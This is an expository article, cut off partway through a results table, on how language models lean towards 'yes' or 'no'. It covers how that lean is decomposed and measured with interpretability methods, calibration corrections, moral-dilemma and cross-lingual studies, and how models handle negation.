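# Answer-Polarity Priors: Where Transformers Encode a Default Yes or No

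## What an answer-polarity prior is and how researchers look for one

An answer-polarity prior is a language model's tendency to answer yes or no regardless of what the question is about. A model with a strong negative prior answers "No" too readily on any subject, whether the question is about chemistry, ethics or whether a piece of code works. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. Papers use "yes-no bias", "acquiescence bias" or "negative bias" for several different phenomena, some of which have little to do with the word "Yes".

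The lean matters in practice because language models now answer many yes-or-no questions when they screen content, grade other models' answers and advise on whether an action is acceptable. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, observes that evaluators usually take the "yes" or "no" as the model's judgment. Researchers can show that a lean exists by counting answers, but to find out where it arises, they have to look at the vectors the network computes between the prompt and the answer.

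### One question, two scores

Suppose a prompt contains the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the proposed answer "Canberra", and then "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." The model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. If "Yes" gets 14.2 and "No" gets 11.7, the logit difference is 2.5, which makes "Yes" about twelve times as probable as "No", since e^2.5 ≈ 12. The numbers here and in the worked example below are made up for illustration.

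The difference of 2.5 alone doesn't show that geography produced it, because a model that scored "Yes" 2.5 above "No" on every prompt would give the same answer. Changing "Canberra" to "Sydney" helps test this. If the difference drops to −2.9, the content clearly matters. But the midpoint of the two values is −0.2, so the model also seems to have a slight default towards "No". Two prompts can't show what kind of default this is. It could be a bias towards the word "No", towards whichever answer occupies its position in the instruction, or against calling answers correct.

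Sentence polarity is whether a statement is affirmative, like "Canberra is the capital of Australia", or negated, like "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". Either kind of statement can be true or false. Question polarity is whether a question asks about the positive property, as in "Is the proposed answer correct?", or its opposite, as in "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" The answer word is the token the model outputs, and the verdict is the assessment that word expresses, so "Yes" to "correct?" and "No" to "incorrect?" express the same verdict. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the verdict from the judgment, which is the model's internal assessment of the content. A model's judgment may be right even when it expresses the wrong verdict because the instructions changed.

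Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, is a different behaviour because it depends on the user having stated an opinion. If the prompt includes "I think it's Sydney", a sycophantic model will call "Sydney" correct, answering "Yes" or "No" depending on the question. Huang distinguishes sycophancy from yes-no bias because the prompts in that study express no user view.

A model's "yes" or "no" can also be a misleading guide to its verdict, especially after a negative question. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) starts from the linguistics of such questions. An English speaker who does not agree can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "Yes" or "No", while a Japanese *hai* to a neutral negative question confirms the negative. "Yes" means "I agree" under a polarity mapping and "I do not agree" under a truth mapping. The researchers asked models to open with yes or no and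 then finish the sentence. The opening word, read by a fixed polarity rule, contradicted the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. A question like "Is it incorrect?" avoids most of this ambiguity because it names the opposite property without negating the question itself.

### From the prompt to the logit difference

The models concerned are transformers. For each token position a transformer carries a vector of some thousands of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) of each layer, a small feed-forward network, then transforms what stands at one position without looking at the others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the result after L layers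 as a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to L.

Here h_0 is the vector for the input token itself. At the last position of the prompt the model turns h_L into scores with its output projection, a matrix W_U that holds one vector per vocabulary token. The logit of "Yes" is the inner product of h_L with the vector for "Yes". Subtracting the same expression for "No" gives

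Δ = (W_U(Yes) − W_U(No)) · h_L.

So the choice between the two words depends only on where the final state lies along one direction, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains for any pair of answers. Because h_L is a sum, Δ is roughly a sum too. Each head and each MLP adds an amount, positive for "Yes" and negative for "No". Researchers call this decomposition direct logit attribution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also splits each head's share among the prompt tokens from which the head drew its information.

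The sum is only approximate because the model rescales h_L just before the projection, and the scale depends on the whole vector. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *How Language Models Process Negation* that the sum holds only if one fixes that scale. In practice, the sum can be very accurate. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a study of how models pick up arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, Gao and Gao (2026) added up the contributions of all heads and MLPs and came within 0.05 of the model's logit on every prompt.

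A more serious limit is that the method counts only direct effects, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) notes when defining it. A head in an early layer might detect the "in-" of "incorrect" and so determine the answer, yet write nothing along the Yes-minus-No direction. Its direct score would be zero, and the method would attribute the effect to whichever later component uses its output.

### Four terms in one answer

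A constructed example shows how much a single logit difference can hide. Let t be the judged truth, +1 if the model takes the proposed answer to be right and −1 if it takes it to be wrong. Let q be the question polarity, +1 for "correct?" and −1 for "incorrect?". Write the logit difference as

Δ = b + u·q + w·t + c·t·q.

The term b is the lean to the word "Yes", the same for every prompt. The term u is a preference for the affirmative verdict "the answer is correct", whichever word carries it: it pushes towards "Yes" under "correct?" and towards "No" under "incorrect?". The term w is judgment that ignores the question's negation, so that a right answer attracts a "Yes" even when the question is "Is it incorrect?". Only c is judgment mapped correctly onto the question. Suppose the four combinations give these values:

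| Proposed answer | Question | Δ | Answer word | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judged right (t = +1) | "correct?" (q = +1) | 2.5 | Yes | correct |
| judged wrong (t = −1) | "correct?" (q = +1) | −2.9 | No | incorrect |
| judged right (t = +1) | "incorrect?" (q = −1) | −2.1 | No | correct |
| judged wrong (t = −1) | "incorrect?" (q = −1) | 0.5 | Yes | incorrect |

Four equations determine four unknowns, and each solution is an average with suitable signs:

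- b = (2.5 − 2.9 − 2.1 + 0.5) / 4 = −0.5
- u = (2.5 − 2.9 + 2.1 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.3
- w = (2.5 + 2.9 − 2.1 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.7
- c = (2.5 + 2.9 + 2.1 + 0.5) / 4 = 2.0

This model is biased toward the word "No", slightly biased toward calling things correct, and only partly accounts for the negation in the question. It still gets all four answers right, so an accuracy score would reveal none of this. The terms can change the model's answers when its judgment is weak. For example, suppose t = −0.3 for a wrong answer that the model only weakly judges to be wrong. The difference is −1.01 under "correct?" and −0.41 under "incorrect?", so the model answers "No" to both questions and contradicts itself.

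Testing fewer than four cells can give a misleading estimate of the lean. Asking only "correct?" gives a midpoint of −0.2, which is b + u, because an opposite preference of 0.3 partly cancels the lean of −0.5. Flipping the question but testing only right answers gives +0.2, which looks like a lean to "Yes", and testing only wrong answers gives −1.2. Both of these midpoints mix b with w, and weighting right and wrong answers equally cancels w and recovers the lean. Huang and colleagues use a related calculation on shares of replies. They ask each question in both wordings, take the average share endorsing a reference proposition as the judgment, and take half the difference between the shares as the bias. They describe the result as an operational decomposition, not as pure judgment and pure bias.

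That caution also applies to the four-term version, because t stands for the model's judgment and researchers usually have only the benchmark's label. If a model judges every right answer to be right but also judges 15% of the wrong ones to be right, sorting the prompts by label adds 0.15·c = 0.3 to the estimate of u. A model with no preference for the affirmative verdict would then appear to have exactly the preference in the example. Mistaking wrong answers for right ones and having a bias towards saying "correct" can produce the same outputs, which is one good reason to examine the model's internals.

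The term b combines several biases. If the instruction always reads "Answer Yes or No", then "Yes" always comes first, and b mixes the bias for or against the word with the bias for or against its position. Huang separates the two by reversing the order. If b is −0.5 with "Yes" first and −0.1 with "No" first, half the sum gives −0.3 for the word and half the difference gives −0.2 for position, a bias against whichever option comes first. The word component still includes a preference for affirming whatever the question asks. Huang calls this preference verdict attachment and isolates it by using neutral labels ("A" for yes, "B" for no) and varying both their order and which label means yes. Because affirming the question always means answering "Yes" in a yes/no format, verdict attachment is part of b, not u. This kind of distinction already matters for real results. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence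 Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a tendency to agree and found, in English, a bias toward the word "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement.

### Reading and changing internal states

Researchers can apply the same signed averages to each component's direct contribution to Δ, which gives every head and MLP its own b, u, w and c for direct effects. They use a few other methods to study indirect effects, and much of the disagreement about where polarity is located comes from drawing conclusions that a method can't support.

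The logit lens multiplies the residual stream after a middle layer by the output projection W_U to show which tokens score highest at that point. For a yes/no question, this gives one Δ per layer, and plotting these values shows the depth at which one word begins to score higher than the other. Barez and colleagues point out that the method assumes a middle layer stores information in the same format as the last layer. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the judgment is not yet in that format. The tuned lens reduces this problem by learning a correction for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to show what the model will eventually output rather than what the layer is doing. Neither lens can establish a cause, because both only read the model's activations without changing them.

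A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict a label, such as whether the proposed answer is correct. Jang and colleagues use a very simple probe they call a readout, which is the mean state for correct answers minus the mean state for incorrect ones. They score it by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. A good score shows that a linear classifier can extract the information, but poor accuracy does not show that the information is absent, since it may take a nonlinear form. Barez and colleagues recommend training the probe on random labels as a control task, to check how much of its success comes from the classifier's own capacity.

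Such controls do not catch one confound in polarity experiments. If every training prompt asks "Is it correct?", then q is always +1, and the judgment t equals the mapped answer t·q. A probe trained on those prompts may have learned either the judgment or the upcoming "Yes", and its accuracy will be the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, the prompts have to include the opposite question, where the predictions of a probe that tracks the answer word should be inverted relative to t.

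A probe can also decode information that the model does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this, and the reverse, in an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, the vectors for the objects influenced the predicted count, although probes could barely decode the count from them. In the last layer, probes decoded the count easily, but the vectors no longer influenced the prediction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) adds that a probe does not identify a unique direction, since two quite different directions in a medical question-answering study classified failures almost equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5% in a three-way task.

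Researchers use activation patching to test for causes. They run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how far Δ moves. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two versions of this test. Denoising copies an activation from the intact run into the corrupted one to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the intact run to test whether the original activation is necessary for the behaviour. The results can differ. In their example about the words "Nobel" and "Peace", noising finds an attention head, a neuron and the word embeddings, while denoising finds only the neuron. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success in one direction does not show that the patched component is the mechanism, because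 other pathways may work equally well. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and corruption method can also change the conclusion.

Good patching experiments use prompts that match token for token except in one place. Gao and Gao replaced one example sentence in a prompt with a sentence of the other class, and the model's margin for the right label changed by −2.87. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length changed the margin by 0.08, which shows that the class mattered, not the particular wording. Matched pairs make a default answer hard to find, though, because patching locates what differs between two runs, and a constant lean is the same in both. If a head pushes equally towards "No" in both runs, copying its output from one to the other doesn't change Δ.

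Ablation disables a component to see what the model does without it. Gao and Gao replace an attention head's output with its average over many prompts, which keeps the network near its normal operating range. But a constant push towards "No" is part of that average, so mean-ablation leaves it in place. Setting the output to zero would remove the push but could put the model in states it never otherwise reaches, a risk that *reward-lens* (2026) flags for zero ablation in particular. Zhou and colleagues compromise by letting a head attend only to the first token and the current one, which receive 64% to 80% of the attention anyway in the models they tested. The head can then no longer fetch information from other tokens.

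Ablation needs controls as much as patching does. Gao and Gao ablated six heads that they had identified as writing class information, which did no more damage than ablating six random heads in the same layers, because about twenty heads contributed to writing that information. So if ablating a component has no effect, that is weak evidence that the component plays no part.

Sparse autoencoders let researchers study finer units than heads and layers. They approximate an activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used them to break down a True/False probe on the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe weights them, and separately by how sensitive the model's own True-minus-False logit difference is to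 them. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both lists, so most of the features this probe weighted heavily were not the ones the answer was most sensitive to. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the flips were not a by-product of breaking it. The study covered only one layer and one deceptive instruction, and the autoencoder's reconstruction was imperfect, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original activations.

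Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its residual stream while it runs, then measure the change in its output. The direction often comes from a probe, or from the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts. A consistent effect is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but it does not show how the model normally computes the answer. A large enough push in almost any direction changes the output, so Gao and Gao limit the size of the push to what the model itself uses and compare the effect with that of random directions of equal length.

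A vector that produces more "Yes" under "Is it correct?" could be acting on the word, on the verdict or on the judgment. Repeating the test with "Is it incorrect?" helps separate these, because a vector acting on the word would still raise "Yes", while one acting on the verdict would now raise "No". Another check is to change the response labels. Jang and colleagues added their readout direction at a middle layer and measured the score of the response meaning "correct" minus that of the response meaning "incorrect". This difference rose by 2.39 per unit when the responses were "Yes" and "No", by 1.30 when "A" meant correct and by 0.46 when "B" did, while random directions had essentially no effect. The direction therefore affects more than the word "Yes", since it works when that word is not an option. Part of its effect may still depend on the response format, given the drop from 2.39 to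 0.46.

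## Do models lean towards yes or no?

Most language models that researchers have tested lean towards "yes" or "no" on yes/no questions, but the direction varies between models. The same model can also lean towards "yes" on one set of questions and "no" on another. Some of the lean depends on the answer word, and some on the order in which the prompt lists the answers. In a few models, it depends on whether the answer affirms the question.

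### A default measured with no content

One way to measure a model's default answer is to give it an input with no content to judge. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 two film reviews labelled "Negative" and "Positive", followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

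Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input and picks the larger result. If a real review gets 60% "Positive", the corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". This is equivalent to subtracting a constant, here ln(0.618/0.382) ≈ 0.48, from the logit difference for every input that shares the same prompt. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

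A model's lean towards one answer changes with the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt's examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, the smallest GPT-3 they tested answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.

An input meant to be empty can also have content that affects the answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that when "N/A" fills both slots of a task that compares two texts, the model leans towards "entailment", perhaps because the two strings match. Yes/no questions can have a similar problem, since the sensible answer to "Is N/A the capital of Australia?" is no.

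### Factual questions in sixteen open models

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, measured the lean on real questions instead. They tested 16 open-weight models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo), eight of them base models and the other eight their instruction-tuned versions. One dataset contains questions about properties, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, or whether a trolley does. The other pairs a sentence of context, such as "Chao is making Yan's job easier", with a question, such as whether Chao is helping Yan. Half the correct answers in each dataset are "yes", so they could define the bias as the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions.

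Models from the same family leaned the same way on a given dataset and prompt, but the direction could change with the dataset or the prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned towards "yes" on the property questions, and three of them leaned towards "no" on the context questions. Adding an instruction and two worked examples changed MPT's slight lean towards "yes" on the property questions into a lean towards "no".

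The researchers then tried two corrections. The generic one measures how probable "Yes" and "No" are directly after the token that marks the start of a text, with no question at all, and subtracts those values. The specific one uses 80% of the dataset to compute

c = (1/2n) · Σ [log p(Yes | question i) − log p(No | question i)],

which is half the average gap between the two answers. Shifting the two scores by c in opposite directions makes their averages equal, and the researchers test the result on the remaining 20%.

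The specific correction changed the average lean by between −91% and −106%, nearly eliminating it, and raised accuracy by 1% to 7% in relative terms. The generic correction was erratic when the prompt included worked examples. It removed only 56% of the lean on the property questions, and on the context questions it left a lean of about the same size in the opposite direction. Much of the lean must therefore come from what the network computes from the prompt, because a measurement without context should have captured any fixed advantage of "Yes" over "No".

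The success of the specific correction is weaker evidence about what kind of lean it removed. The property questions are never paired with questions about the opposite property, so a model that rates most properties as plausible would get the same score as one that prefers the word "Yes". In the notation of the earlier worked example, the measure gives b + u.

### Does "no" mean disagreement?

Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, by roughly 10% according to one estimate. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tests whether models do the same. Braun had five models classify 7,602 passages of legal text in English, German and Polish, and varied what "yes" and "no" mean by wording each question in five ways. For a contract clause, the neutral wording offers "Valid" or "Void" as answers. Another wording asks whether the clause is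 valid, two ask whether the model agrees or disagrees that it is, and the last uses the phrase "don't you agree".

In English, all five models chose the first option less often when the question took a yes/no form. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, chose the second option 479 times under the neutral wording but answered "No" 1,391 times under the plain yes/no wording. Four of the five models also answered "No" under the "disagree" wording more often than they chose the second option under the neutral wording. Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

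The comparison for the "disagree" wording does not support that conclusion. Answering "No" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, which is the first option. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times under the neutral wording but answered "No" to the "disagree" question only 1,390 times. It therefore answered "No" less often than its neutral choices imply, as did the other four models.

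The counts also allow a test that does not need the neutral wording. "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" have opposite answers, so a consistent model should say "Yes" to exactly one of them for each passage, and to half of the questions overall. Adding up the English answers gives the following:

| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | "Yes" across both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
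| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

By this measure, four of the models lean towards "Yes" in English and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. The same calculation gives 53% to 81% in Polish and 43% to 67% in German. Braun's data do show that the English yes/no wordings made models choose the first option less often. One possible reason is that the neutral wording always printed that option first, so a preference for the first position may have inflated the baseline.

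### Moral dilemmas and the word "no"

Better evidence for a lean towards "no" comes from moral questions. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave models and people the same realistic dilemmas. Unlike the people, the models tended to answer "no", and Cheung told 404 Media that this difference made the result surprising.

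Cheung and colleagues suspect that companies introduce the bias when they fine-tune models to behave well. But in Bhatt and Ivanova's study, the instruction-tuned models were less biased than the base versions, by 0.04 to 0.17 on average on a scale from −1 to 1. Both could be right, since training a model to be cautious about harmful acts might well produce more "no" answers to dilemmas about sacrificing someone, but not to questions about iguanas.

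In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, the July version of the study, Huang (2026) took the lean to "no" as established and asked what it consists of. The expanded version, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, covers ten models in 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. It uses 20 dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues, about matters such as assisted suicide, ransom payments and killing a tyrant. The main analysis leaves out two veterinary dilemmas because several models refused to answer them.

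Each dilemma has an action that a cost-benefit calculation favours, and the basic pair of prompts differs in one word: "Do you approve" of the action, or "Do you oppose" it? Let p₊ be the share of replies that endorse the action when endorsing it takes a "yes", and p₋ the share that endorse it when that takes a "no". Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

Here z measures the model's stance and b measures its bias. A model that always endorses the action has p₊ = p₋ = 1, which gives z = 1 and b = 0. A model that always answers "no" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, which gives z = 0 and b = −1. The share of "yes" answers across both questions is (1 + b)/2.

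This b is only the apparent bias. Huang splits it into a word part and a position part by reversing the order of the options, as described earlier. To measure verdict attachment separately, Huang replaces the words with letters and uses eight prompts per dilemma, one for each combination of verb, letter meaning and letter order. The other effects cancel out across the eight prompts, so verdict attachment is the share of replies that mean yes minus the share that mean no.

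Two models with their reasoning switched off show how much the results can differ:

| Component | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias, "yes" listed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, letters A and B | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 answers "yes" to fewer than 5% of the questions when "yes" is listed first. If asked only "Do you approve?", it would seem to condemn nearly every action, but it also answers "no" when asked whether it opposes them. Listing "no" first reduces the bias to −0.49. When the answers are letters, the tendency to reject almost disappears, but the model favors one letter over the other. These details are less certain than the size of the effect, because the letter results for this model come from 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and the verdict attachment was −0.13 with the numerals 1 and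 2.

### Why a flipped question can miss the bias

GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an audit that asks each question both ways and in both orders. It answers "yes" to 46% of the questions when "yes" comes first, which is close to even. When it answers with letters, though, it chooses the one that means yes 71% of the time. It chooses that letter about 57% of the time when asked whether it approves of the action, and about 85% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. If the model were consistent, those two figures would add up to 100%.

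The audit doesn't detect this because in a yes/no format the affirmative verdict always comes with the word "yes". Flipping the verb cancels the effect of the model's moral stance, and reversing the order cancels the effect of position, but neither separates the word from the verdict. The yes/no prompts therefore can't show whether a word component of −0.03 is the sum of a bias towards affirming and a similarly strong bias against the word "yes", or whether the bias towards affirming is weak when the answers are words and strong when they are letters.

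The July version reported that verdict attachment was near zero in every frontier model tested, but the expanded panel changed that result. With the letters A and B, verdict attachment was also +0.26 in Claude Sonnet 5 and +0.22 in GPT-5.4 mini, both with reasoning off.

Huang also tested a second way of reversing the question. The first set of prompts replaced "approve" with "oppose", while the second rewrote the whole question so that "yes" endorsed the alternative action. With the second set, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared where there had been almost none. When Huang sent Luna identical prompts again after 3 to 14 days, it gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time, but its average stance over the dilemmas barely moved, so ordinary noise does not explain the drop. The verdict attachment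 therefore depends on how the question is worded as well as on the model.

Reasoning also changes the mixture. As reasoning effort increased, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, while its apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 closer to zero. At maximum reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly all of its position bias, but its bias towards "no" remained.

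### The judgment moves less than the answer

These results would be less interesting if the models had no stable stance on the dilemmas. To check, Huang asked them to rate how acceptable each action and its alternative were, using different scales and wordings and reversing the endpoints. On a stance axis from −1 to +1, ratings of the same dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across these forms, while the dilemmas themselves spread over most of the axis.

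Huang also asked the models what they would do and let them answer freely. Of the 23,035 replies, 97.5% committed to a course of action, and the stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. The yes/no bias therefore seems to arise mostly when the model has to turn a judgment into one of two prescribed answers. This behavioural evidence does not identify a layer, but it suggests that the judgment and the bias could be separable inside the network.

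The same ratings explain why the bias appears on some questions and not others. Huang models the two endorsement shares as

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s),

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the stance from the ratings, m is the push from the answer format and s describes how gradually the answers follow the stance. Take m = −0.3 and s = 0.3. At θ = 0, where the model is torn, p₊ is 0.27 and p₋ is 0.73, so b = −0.46. At θ = 0.9 the shares are 0.88 and 0.98, and b is only −0.10. The push is the same in both cases, but a strong judgment hides it.

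A bias near zero can therefore mean different things. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off had 17 of the 18 dilemmas near its tipping point and still showed almost no word bias, which is fairly good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near its tipping point, and according to the fit, its low score comes from a push towards "no" and an opposing push towards the first option.

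Huang tested the formula blind on ten new dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5. It predicted an average word bias of −0.44 and a position bias of −0.37, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. The formula describes averages reasonably well but does not yet explain single answers. Its predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and for position, reusing the old average would have worked better.

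### What "yes" affirms in six languages

Huang and colleagues extended the measurements to English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. They asked eight models about up to 105 short moral stories and collected 1.1 million replies. They worded the questions in both evaluative directions, for example asking whether a character's action was wrong and whether it was right.

Answers to plain yes/no questions leaned towards "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language, with an average bias of −0.11. This study halves the difference between the two wordings, so −0.11 is equivalent to −0.22 on the dilemma study's scale, or "yes" in about 39% of replies. Model averages ranged from −0.05 for GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol to −0.19 for Qwen3.8-27B. More than half of the variation came from specific combinations of model and language, so neither a model nor a language has a single fixed bias.

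The same models leaned the other way when each answer was a letter that stood for a full sentence, such as "I oppose what Elsa did". They preferred the sentence containing the term the question had named, which amounts to affirming the question. The preference averaged +0.08 and again held in every combination of model and language. This slight inclination to affirm makes it hard to explain the models' reluctance to say "yes" as a general tendency to reject. Huang and colleagues interpret the inclination as an echo of the question's wording, and it disappeared when the question was negative.

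Negative questions such as "Wasn't it wrong?" make "yes" ambiguous in the way described earlier. A speaker who thinks the act was wrong answers "Yes, it was wrong" in a polarity-based system and "No, it was wrong" in a truth-based one. Linguists usually class English as polarity-based and Japanese as truth-based. German and French have special words, *doch* and *si*, for rejecting a negative statement. These categories aren't strict, and speakers of the same language can use both kinds of answer.

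The models are just as mixed. The table shows the share of replies whose opening word followed the polarity-based system, judging by the sentence after it. The questions are English equivalents of each construction.

| Construction | English | French | German | Chinese | Korean | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
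| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.41 | not tested |
| "Do you not agree?" | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

To interpret a "yes", a reader needs to know the construction as well as the language, because in English the share falls from 0.99 to 0.22 between two constructions that both contain "not". Sometimes the reader also needs to know which model answered. For the Japanese equivalent of "Do you not oppose?", Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen mostly follow the polarity-based system, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral Medium 3.5 mostly follow the truth-based one.

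This causes the gap mentioned earlier, where the opening word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. Another AI model judged what each sentence meant, so Huang and colleagues had stronger judges recheck a sample of the contradictions. The stronger judges agreed with the first model's reading of the sentence in 93% to 96% of cases after negative questions, but only about half the time after plain ones, which suggests that the true rate for plain questions is closer to 1.6%.

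The models' underlying judgments hardly changed between plain and negative questions. Their free sentences correlated with published human ratings of wrongness at 0.63 for both. When the yes/no word was read by a fixed polarity rule, its correlation with those ratings fell from 0.60 for plain questions to 0.25 for negative ones. Under that rule, the measured bias also changed sign in 19 of the 48 combinations, although the main change was in the meaning of "yes".

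### What a localisation study has to balance

If a researcher compares activations before "Yes" and "No" answers using one fixed question format, the resulting direction could represent any of these things. The prompts have to vary enough to distinguish them. Each topic needs eight prompts, covering every combination of a right or wrong proposed answer, a question asking whether it is "correct" or "incorrect", and the order of "yes" and "no". Another sixteen prompts replace "yes" and "no" with letters, with each letter meaning yes in half of them.

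The letters need this balancing because they can affect a model's answer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral answers. In the dilemma study, Sonnet 4.5's preference between A and B was more than ten times as large as its verdict attachment.

The result for Luna is a reason to reverse the question in more than one way, since a component that seems to favour affirmation with both "approve" and "oppose" may not do so when the whole question changes. The main set should exclude negative questions like "Wasn't it correct?", because "yes" and "no" have no fixed meaning as answers to them. The prompts should also leave out the user's opinions, which would bias the model towards agreeing with the user.

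The test should include questions on which the model is undecided. If the model is certain of every answer, its replies will show no lean even when some component pushes steadily towards "No". Measuring the logit difference instead of counting answers also helps, because the difference can change even when the reply doesn't. Reasoning should be off, or the same in every condition, since it can remove one kind of bias and leave another.

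Researchers also have to measure the lean in the specific model whose internals they plan to study. The strongest effects in the dilemma study come from Claude and GPT models, whose weights are not public. Other work has found a lean to "No" in open models on reasoning tasks. Huang ran part of the battery on two open-weight models, and they resembled neither Sonnet 4.5 nor each other. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B had a verdict attachment of +0.26 with the letters A and B as labels, while Qwen3.6-35B had one of +0.29 with Chinese yes/no words. A search of either model for components that raise the logit of "No" could miss a preference for affirming the question.

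## How a model processes the word "not"

To judge "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", or to answer "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", a model has to carry the negation from its place in the prompt to the position where it chooses the next word. Researchers have mostly studied this with sentence completions, in which "not" should change the noun that comes next. They found that models detect "not" within a few layers but often complete the sentence as if it weren't there.

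Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, asked BERT, an early transformer, to fill the blank in "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". Its first choice was "fly" both times. On their largest set of facts, about 20,000, the larger version of BERT gave the same first answer to the plain and negated sentences 45% of the time. They also put a distracting word before the sentence, and BERT completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". Both results suggest that BERT was choosing words associated with others in the prompt. However, BERT could learn negation. After they fine-tuned it to classify sentences from a small artificial corpus as true or false, it classified every unseen sentence correctly.

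Much newer models still make this mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a negation, and checked whether the answer changed. A model that names Madrid as the capital of Spain should name something else when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models they tested repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases on average, including 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it tended to repeat it.

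### Detecting "not" but still answering "frog"

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause inside six base models of about 7 billion parameters each. They used pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt has its own correct word, here "frog" and "dog". They wrote 81 questions by hand, used GPT-4 to bring the total to 162, and put each question into four sentence templates, which gave 648 entries. A model is right on a prompt if it gives the correct word a higher logit than the pair's other word.

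| Model | Accuracy, affirmative prompts | Accuracy, negated prompts | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
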